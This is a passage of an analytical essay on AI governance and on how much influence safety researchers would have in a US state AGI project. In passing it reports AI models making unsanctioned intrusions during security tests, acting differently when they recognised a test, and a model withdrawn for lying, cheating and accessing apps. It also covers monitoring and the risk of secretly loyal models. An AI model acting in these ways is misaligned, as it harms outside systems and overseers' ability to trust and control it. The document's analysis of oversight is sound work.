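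Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 attempts, and the remaining five models took none.

The testers had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. The institute had judged this acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Errors in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve in the intended way. Nobody was monitoring the attempts as they ran. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the tests within an hour.

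NASA had made a similar mistake with the O-rings, when it treated a risk as acceptable because earlier flights had survived it. The institute's report does not mention any separate body that had to agree open internet access was still safe. Such a body might have asked sooner whether it was.

Company testers were making comparable mistakes at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a faulty set-up in an outside firm's test environment, whereas the institute had opened the connection on purpose. A researcher who moves from a company to a government won't necessarily find safer testing just because nobody there is trying to sell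 the model.

The institute published its mistakes a week after finding them and planned an outside review by METR. It is introducing live monitoring, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from October, describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they more often said that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had really improved.

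### CAISI under Trump

CAISI began in the Commerce Department under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name in 2025. By October 2026 it had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. OpenAI may have spent that much on compute just to investigate the Hugging Face breach. CAISI has also lost staff. Elizabeth Kelly, its director under Biden, went to Anthropic, and Trump officials reportedly criticised the company for hiring her.

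The centre had three heads within four months in 2026. The administration hired Collin Burns as director in April and removed him in less than a week, according to *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (24matins, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without giving a reason, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) and other reports. The Hugging Face breach happened the same month, and the government particularly needed people who understood frontier models. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would become acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

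The White House has taken closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials in the spring to help manage it. Three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House and report to those two officials. According to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, some critics worry that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump might bring it prominence and money.

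Both are possible, and the British institute shows that a testing body can benefit from having the head of government's attention. But the institute also publishes much of what it finds, while CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. If CAISI's researchers now warn the White House about a model, nobody outside will know whether officials quietly acted on the warning or did nothing.

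The table shows how the two bodies compared in late 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million, with £120 million more announced | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Far fewer, with recent departures |
| Unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Leadership | Two directors | An acting head with another full-time job |
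| Test results | Publishes many of them | Has stopped publishing |

The US government can restrict access to a model without any published test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the stated reason as "undefined national security concerns". The order was apparently why Anthropic's best models spent twenty days off the market. CAISI belongs to the same department, but outsiders cannot tell whether its researchers prompted the order, opposed it or heard about it afterwards.

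OpenAI proposed in June to make CAISI the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and for measuring how far AI systems improve themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would also write the main state AI laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, so OpenAI would have gained something from it too.

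### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Testers in both countries rely on companies to cooperate. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, found that it also relied on a company, Anthropic, and objected to that reliance.

Claude had reached the military largely through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the later court ruling. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

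The department based most of its case on a memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later became a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Michael objected to the refusal and to Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised its concerns with Palantir, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

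On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. The label bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million, and an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. dropped plans to put hundreds of millions into the company.

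### The courts

The department had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. She thought the government was probably punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's contracting position, which the First Amendment forbids. She set that designation aside in August.

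The other designation rested on a 2018 supply chain law, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives don't matter. The court found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

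Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the department would need new versions of Claude, and each would come with whatever limits Anthropic had trained into it. They also rejected the free speech argument, saying the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. They wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

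Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was considering further review. The company could seek that review from a larger panel of the same court or from the Supreme Court, and appeals in the two cases may go on for years. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

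### How far a supplier can set limits

Anthropic kept its limits. The government could exclude the company but did not make it produce a version of Claude without them. Despite the sanctions, Anthropic went public in November. In June, three months after the designation, it reportedly had half a dozen engineers working on offensive cyber operations with the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, so officials evidently still wanted the models for some purposes.

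Anthropic had much less control over what the military did. OpenAI reportedly rushed to make its own deal with the department, without the constraints that Anthropic had sought, and Google and xAI were already supplying models. If the department would otherwise have used Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, it could now use another company's model, so Anthropic's refusal may have delayed those uses by little more than the months it took to switch. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, do without frontier models or try to compel a company to drop the limits.

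The dispute, like the Franck committee's objection to bombing a city, was about what the government may do with a technology that works. Anthropic was not warning that Claude would malfunction. But the majority's reading of the law seems broad enough to cover limits with a purely technical purpose. A company that trained its model to refuse orders it could not carry out safely would also restrict what the model does, and under the court's reasoning its good motives would not help its case.

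### Why an employee is in a weaker position

The department had to negotiate with Anthropic because Anthropic owned Claude. A state project would own or at least control its models, and its researchers would have no contract in which to prohibit autonomous weapons. They could advise against a use, report it if they thought it unlawful, or resign.

Anthropic also had other customers and could afford two lawsuits, whereas an employee might lose a security clearance along with the job. Free speech law also protects government employees less. Anthropic won in California by arguing that the government had punished it for speaking publicly, but the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A safety researcher's memo to the project's director would normally fall under that rule, so the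 researcher would have to rely on whistleblower laws.

An employee of a company that works for the project would be somewhere in between. The company might set limits on the employee's behalf, as Anthropic's founders did, but only while its leaders were willing to accept the consequences. Since the ruling in September, leaders at other companies have a better idea of what those consequences could be.

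Government researchers might know more than company researchers about how the military uses AI. In June Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. Someone with a clearance inside a state project might be able to find out. But they would have to be careful how they asked, because the Pentagon treated one Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as evidence that the company was a security risk.

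## How far the company record predicts influence in a state project

A researcher offered a job in a state project could not look up how it treats its safety staff, so the companies' record is the nearest substitute. But most of that record comes from the companies themselves or from people who left them, and a government would change several of the conditions that produced it.

### Who gets heard

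People who lose an argument about safety and leave have more reason to talk about it than people who win one and stay. They are also freer to talk, because current staff have promised confidentiality and still have to work with the managers they would be describing. Carlsmith (2025) showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, his post on why he was taking a job on the design of Claude's character, to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, and the staff may not have changed anything. But an account that an employer sees before publication is unlikely to be as awkward for the employer as it could have been.

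Current staff occasionally speak up, as Hubinger did after Coxon resigned, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) treated such support as new.

The people who speak out when they leave are unusual too. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that may be misaligned, has talked to many people who left companies they thought were not cautious enough. In the comments on his essay *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he wrote that most of them had not directly criticised their employers, and that they had usually left because the job was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. A commenter replied that about six people had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Both can be right, in which case the public complaints come from a minority of the people who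 were unhappy.

Successes are harder to see because nobody resigns or issues a statement when a manager quietly drops a plan after a warning. Companies do announce restraint that reflects well on them. When OpenAI presented the safeguards for Astra, which it launched in September, it reported in the same article that it had restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of Astra's delay. Such news may lead readers to trust the company more, whereas managers have no reason to announce that they ignored a warning.

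Accounts from staff who left, and successes that go unreported, make safety staff look less influential than they are, while company announcements make them look more influential. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out. In a classified project, unhappy staff could not complain in public, but officials could still release good news. A state project with no public resignations might therefore be as troubled as OpenAI.

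### How much one event should change a mind

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much different kinds of evidence should count. Suppose someone initially thinks a company's safety staff are equally likely to have substantial leverage or little. Under Bayes' rule, each new event multiplies the odds of substantial leverage by the event's probability if staff have substantial leverage, divided by its probability if they have little.

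| Evidence | Probability if leverage is substantial | Probability if leverage is little | Odds of substantial leverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| A public resignation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 to 3 |
| Then a cancelled release, with no outside pressure | 0.3 | 0.05 | 4 to 1 |
| Or a cancelled release, under outside pressure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 to 1 |

The resignation barely changes the odds that safety staff have influence, because people resign publicly even from companies that listen to their safety staff. The cancellation raises those odds much more, since a company that ignores its safety staff would rarely give up a product on its own. Together, the two events bring the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But if outside pressure gives a company that ignores its safety staff a 20 per cent chance of cancelling, the odds return to even.

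One more resignation would lower the probability from 80 per cent to 73 (from odds of 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1). Even that drop is too large if the resignation was over the same events as an earlier one, as was partly true of Coxon's and Robinson's. Learning that outside pressure could explain the cancellation would lower the probability from 80 per cent to 50. Someone with a week to investigate a company should therefore look into why it cancelled a model before reading another resignation letter.

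The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither row neatly. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk had surged about two weeks earlier, after Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it lost less by holding back one more model than it would have in a year with fewer launches. But the company's own staff found the model's faults before anyone outside knew about them.

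Pressure can also make managers listen to staff they would otherwise overrule. Suppose it raises the chance of cancellation to 0.8 where staff have substantial leverage and to 0.2 where they have little. After the resignation and the cancellation, the odds that staff have substantial leverage are then about 2.7 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. This scenario is closer to what seems to have happened at OpenAI.

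The result would be harder to repeat in a state project. The pressure on OpenAI came from reporters, customers, foreign governments and the prospect of lawsuits. A classified project would have no customers, and few reporters, foreign governments or potential plaintiffs would know what it was doing.

### The five sources of leverage under a government

Resources for safety research could be easier to protect in a state project. Congress would set the project's budget by law, and agencies can generally spend money only for the purpose Congress specified. A separate budget line for safety research would be harder to divert than the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. But if Congress funded the researchers and one director allocated the chips, the researchers could end up in the same position as that team. Presidents have also withheld money that Congress had approved,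 as Trump did with several programmes in 2025.

Even a state project that spent little on safety might give its safety staff more resources than the government's testers have now. Shlegeris imagines a small, unpopular safety team with 3 per cent of a company's compute, and one commenter thought 0.3 per cent more realistic. If a state project had an Apollo-sized budget of $100 billion a year and spent half of it on compute, 0.3 per cent of that compute would be worth $150 million, or 15 times CAISI's whole budget. It would allow less research than that comparison suggests, because experiments on the project's largest models would be very expensive.

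Release gates would change more. In a government project, military rivalry would replace launch events, the most common reason companies rush. The project's director would weigh a delay against the possibility of China building the technology first, rather than against revenue as a company's managers do, and people who think the country's survival is at stake will accept a lot of risk. The project might also use its models in secret for years without releasing any of them, and a safety team that could block only releases could not stop that.

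A single government project would have one advantage over the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set one list of thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. It would not need a clause like OpenAI's about competitors with weaker safeguards, though it would still have to decide what to do about foreign developers.

Leaders' commitments could be more or less durable in a state project than at a company, depending on where they are written. Anthropic's board dropped the company's promise to pause by revising its own policy, whereas Congress would have to pass a new law to drop a promise written into statute. A president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report their safety tests of very large models to the government. Hastings-Woodhouse calls that order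 the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development. Promises by the project's director would last only until the president appointed a new director.

Threats to quit would probably work less well in a state project. If the government had absorbed the frontier companies, a researcher who left could not do the same work anywhere else in the country, so managers would doubt the threat. Security clearances would strengthen it, because a replacement might wait months for one. In the earlier example, a company faced a 50 per cent chance of losing someone who would cost $5 million to replace, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If a state project faced only a 20 per cent chance, but replacement cost $10 million, the expected loss would be $2 million. Clearances would have to raise the replacement cost to $12.5 million, two and a half times the company's, to make up for the lack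 of other employers.

Acting together would also be riskier. Federal employees may not strike, and in 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who did. Government lawyers might try to treat a joint letter threatening resignation, like the one at OpenAI in 2023, as a strike, although it is not one. Employees of a contractor would be freer to act together.

A researcher who wanted to speak out could tell only the few people secrecy law allows, such as the members of Congress who fund the project. If those members were not persuaded, the researcher could not appeal to their voters.

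Quitting and speaking out are the two sources of leverage that staff can use without permission, and a state project would probably weaken both. Whether it strengthened the other three would depend on what Congress, the president and the project's director granted. Company staff who failed to get a promise of chips could leave and say so. Staff in a state project would depend much more on the terms set when they joined.

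### The argument for staying out

Bengio has urged safety researchers to leave the companies, and part of his argument also applies to a state project. He rejects the claim that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does. In his view, "neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely". If he is right, moving the work from a company to the government does not make it acceptable.

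Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, and is joining METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will take over if they stop, but that they may take part in something terrible if they continue. He doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what the newest models do, so he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

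Both men were writing about companies, so applying their argument to a state project is an extension, but a strong one. A classified project would hide frontier AI work from the public even more completely than companies do, and each researcher it recruited would leave one fewer available for outside checks. Recruits might also lend the project their reputations. If senators approved it because respected safety researchers had joined, and those researchers then changed nothing, their influence would be negative. Joining is also harder to reverse than staying out, since a researcher can usually join later but can never speak freely again after learning the project's secrets.

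The weakness in this argument is that outside checks need the cooperation of the organization being checked. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI asked it to. If a state project refused all outside investigators and had no trouble recruiting, researchers who stayed out could speak freely but would know very little about it. Researchers who waited to join would also have less chance to shape the project's rules, because its first employees would write many of them.

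### What ten people could do

Shlegeris imagines ten employees who take misalignment seriously at a company that does not, and asks what they could do. The company is in a hurry and makes only vague statements about AI risk. The employees have little money and less political capital, and they keep their jobs because leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them.

Such a group can use only safety measures that need few resources and don't make anyone else's work harder, because managers will remove any others. Monitoring is a good candidate because the team can do most of the complicated work itself. If a company uses AI agents to write its software, the ten could build a system that reads the agents' activity logs overnight and flags the most suspicious activity for a person to check. The programmers would not have to change anything, and the company might catch a model that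 was sabotaging its code. The ten could also collect evidence of danger to persuade others, or study how to make a model trustworthy enough to be given more work.

Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, but he doesn't usually give that advice to people at Anthropic, which has many. To illustrate why with made-up numbers, if the first ten people lowered the chance of a disaster from 20 per cent to 15, each would reduce it by an average of 0.5 percentage points. If the next ninety lowered it only from 15 to 13, each would reduce it by an average of about 0.02 points.

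Commenters on the essay were less hopeful. One with experience at Google thought almost every useful measure would make someone's work harder, though he allowed that delayed monitoring of internal use might be manageable. He also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. Another commenter said the company could shut the ten out by restricting information between teams, no longer hiring people who worry about misalignment, or doing its most important work in a small trusted group.

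Shlegeris was also writing about companies, and a state project would probably have the first and third of these problems from the start. Classified programmes routinely tell people only what they need for their own work, so a monitoring team might not be allowed to read the logs it was supposed to monitor. His ten people also take advantage of start-ups' habit of letting staff do whatever they can get done, whereas in a government agency even a harmless new tool can need several approvals.

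There are also reasons to hope that safety staff would have more influence in a state project than they have had at companies. Security officials already assume that some employees may be spies and watch for signs of it, so they may find it natural to watch an AI system in the same way. They are also used to imposing inconvenient rules on everybody. Commanders, for their part, want weapons that obey them. Shlegeris mentions a much worse situation, in which a developer at war would be as willing to lose control to AI as to lose to its enemy. Even that developer would probably want a monitor that caught a model disobeying orders, though it would not accept a proposal to slow down.

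### A government that can act on a warning

Altman and Amodei have both said that a company which slows down alone loses ground to the others. Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race. A government could stop all the developers in its territory at once and negotiate with other governments about the rest. Benton adds that companies could currently face antitrust suits if they agreed among themselves to hold back. A government could remove that legal obstacle.

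Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for a state project, which he hoped would have a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety. He did not extend the argument from a government's power to the influence of its safety staff, but an example can make that step quite precise. Suppose five companies each create a fifth of the total risk. A safety team that raises the chance of one company pausing by 30 percentage points removes 6 per cent of the total risk on average. A team that raises the chance of a government pausing all five by 6 points achieves the same. A researcher could therefore be much less persuasive in government and still do as much good. The calculation favours the company team, because it assumes that the other four companies do not speed up when one stops.

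The main gap in the argument is that a government can have this power without building AGI. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's best models off the market. A researcher who wants to get warnings to someone who can stop everyone might do better at CAISI or the White House than in a project whose leaders want to finish a model. The argument favours a state project only if officials would believe their own staff but not a company or a regulator, or if they had no other way to control the companies.

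### Forethought's doubts about a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that combining Western AGI projects would probably be a mistake, though the research group stresses that it is very uncertain. It does not dispute that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but teams inside the project could race each other, and regulation might slow separate companies just as well. A merger would also end some good effects of competition. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

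A state project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead to be able to pause later, but China might respond by pooling its own chips or trying harder to steal the project's models. Safety staff could argue for using a longer lead to pause. But if politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, they would find it difficult to stop when stopping mattered most.

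Forethought's main concern is the concentration of power. When there are several companies, each has competitors with the expertise to recognise its misconduct and something to gain from exposing it. A single project would have no such competitors, and it would be closer to the president. Its leaders might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would have the skill or access to find out. Forethought argues that the project could easily go back on any rules against this. A monopoly that ignored its own charter would face no penalty like the one a company faces when it sells a bad product and loses customers to a competitor.

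If Forethought is right, safety staff in a single project would also have the very sensitive job of detecting whether a model was serving the project's director or the president instead of the country. Few other people would be able to discover this, and the staff might have to report it to those responsible.

Someone can accept all of this and still take the job, because whether a state project should exist is a separate decision from whether to join one that already does. One recruit rarely determines whether a project exists, though a group of well-known researchers might if Congress was waiting to see whether they would take part.

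### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how to make a single US project safer, without taking a position on whether the country should have one. Three of her proposals would give safety staff power they have lacked at the companies.

She wants a channel for technical staff to dissent that would also settle disputes. Many agencies have channels that only make sure leaders hear a complaint. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, an engineer can instead have a three-person panel review a technical disagreement. Ideally, the panel's members have relevant expertise and are outside the engineer's chain of command. In her version, the dissenter could stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them, and could appeal the panel's decision.

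This answers Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI's leaders listened, agreed and did nothing. It would also have helped Boisjoly, whose objection to launching Challenger never reached NASA's top officials. The surrogate might protect people less well than she hopes, since managers can easily guess who complained if only four people have seen a test result. Legal protection is also uncertain, because the federal office that handles whistleblower cases calls it "untested" whether the law covers people who use dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress cover them explicitly and protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The present standard, a "substantial and specific danger", is hard to meet for a risk whose size and timing experts dispute.

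Her second proposal is to let any member of the technical staff stop a training run, as Toyota lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord to stop the line. In the AGI project, a staff member would contact a single designated person, who would pause the run. That person would not use the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would then have to justify the pause to internal reviewers, perhaps within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume.

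At OpenAI, only an alarm from the monitoring system leads to a pause of this kind, and staff could not extend the nine days they reportedly had to test GPT-4o. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a worried employee stop a run without proof of a problem. The obvious danger is sabotage, and she offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. But false alarms might waste little time. If each of 500 employees had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a run in a given year, and each pause lasted six hours, the project would lose about 30 hours a year. OpenAI's two-week halt lasted more than ten times as long.

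The third proposal is for Congress to give binding powers to a civilian board of technical experts. The technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that each step was safe before the project could start training a model, move to the next stage of its training, use it internally or give it access to new systems. The board could refuse permission, whereas Oppenheimer's committee could only advise against the hydrogen bomb and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise its chief executive. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as the most successful programmes in the Navy do.

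Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others. She concedes that the two can't be clearly separated, because fear of a foreign competitor can affect how much danger people will tolerate. The limit would keep the board out of disputes like the one over bombing Japanese cities, where scientists had little success. It would also leave nobody on the safety side with a vote on how the government used a model that worked.

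She acknowledges that nobody may be able to prove very advanced models are safe before the project can train them. Under her design, a board that took its job seriously would then have to refuse approval, possibly for years. Congress might agree to such a rule in general terms, but a project founded to win a race would face great pressure to weaken it as soon as it caused a delay.

### What a determined president could undo

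The table supposes that Congress has enacted all three proposals and that a president wants to train a model the board considers too dangerous.

| Safeguard | What the president could do | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent channel | Appoint officials who ignore its findings | A written record that Congress could demand |
| Pause by technical staff | Order a restart and move the person who stopped the run | A few hours' delay, and routine pauses that never reach the president |
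| Board with binding powers | Dismiss members, leave seats empty or seek a new law | The need to override the board openly, at least in front of Congress |

The board looks strongest on paper and would face the most determined attack. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose its members roughly as the government chooses those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the sites where the government makes nuclear weapons. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The law also requires members of the weapons board to have expertise and allows no more than three of the five to come from one party. This process did not stop Trump from dismissing Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. The month before, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep members of two other independent boards out of office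 while they challenged their dismissals.

Small details of the law would matter, such as whether vacant seats count when calculating a majority. Suppose a board of five must approve a training run by two-thirds of the members in office, so a three-to-two vote in favour falls short. If the president dismisses one of the two opponents, the three supporters become three-quarters of the board, and the run goes ahead the same day. If the law instead requires four votes regardless of how many seats are filled, the dismissal achieves nothing until the Senate confirms a successor who will vote yes.

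No rule inside the executive branch is likely to stop a president whom Congress supports. But most safety decisions are too small to reach the president. People several levels below will usually decide whether to stop a run at three in the morning, which logs to keep or how long a test should last. A safeguard that works at that level can last for years because nobody powerful has a reason to remove it. Shlegeris's modest measures are therefore more durable than the board's veto, though they could not prevent the project from deliberately training a dangerous model.

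### What to ask for before joining

A researcher has the most bargaining power before signing anything. The project still needs to persuade them, and they can still refuse in public. They could ask for the following terms, each of which deals with a way in which staff elsewhere lost influence:

- a fixed share of the project's chip time for safety research, with quarterly figures on how much the researchers received, and a rule that the director cannot take any back without outside approval
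- authority to halt training and internal use as well as release, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to restart
- a minimum time for testing each model that only someone outside the programme can shorten
- written confirmation that a technical dispute about a model's danger counts as a safety disclosure, so that no one can later call it a difference over policy
- the names of an inspector general and a congressional committee whose staff have the clearances to read test results
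- outside evaluators with clearances, and written rules about what staff may tell them
- employment through a company, university or national laboratory that will take the researcher back
- an agreed statement that the researcher may publish on leaving.

The project's lawyers may say, sometimes correctly, that some of these need an act of Congress. The researcher can then ask whether the project's leaders have requested one. If leaders say they want a strong safety team but will not ask Congress to protect its budget, that suggests they are less committed to the team than they say.

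A more direct test is to ask the director for a case in which a safety finding changed a decision against the director's wishes. The director may be unable to describe it to someone without a clearance, but a former official whom the researcher trusts could hear the details and say whether the example was real. A new project will have no such case, but the researcher can ask how its leaders behaved in their last jobs.

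Researchers should make these requests together if they can. The director might easily do without one person who insists on a guaranteed share of the chips, but not without twenty of the thirty people who know how to test the project's models. Agreeing beforehand on the two or three terms that none of them will give up would help. The authority to halt internal use and a reader outside the project probably matter most, because a project can keep its researchers busy and well equipped without letting them affect anything.

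They could also publish their terms before they join, and promise to resign if the project breaks them. Rotblat left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why, so they learned nothing about the project from his departure. If someone who had published terms resigned without explanation, outsiders would still learn something, without being told a secret, unless the project kept its staff list secret too. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that this person would have a 10 per cent chance of resigning within a year if the project kept its terms and an 80 per cent chance if it broke them. A resignation within the year would then multiply outsiders' odds that the project had broken its terms by eight.

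If the project refused every term, a researcher who hoped to stop a dangerous model would have little reason to join. Someone who wanted to build monitoring tools might still accept, especially if hardly anyone else there would build them.
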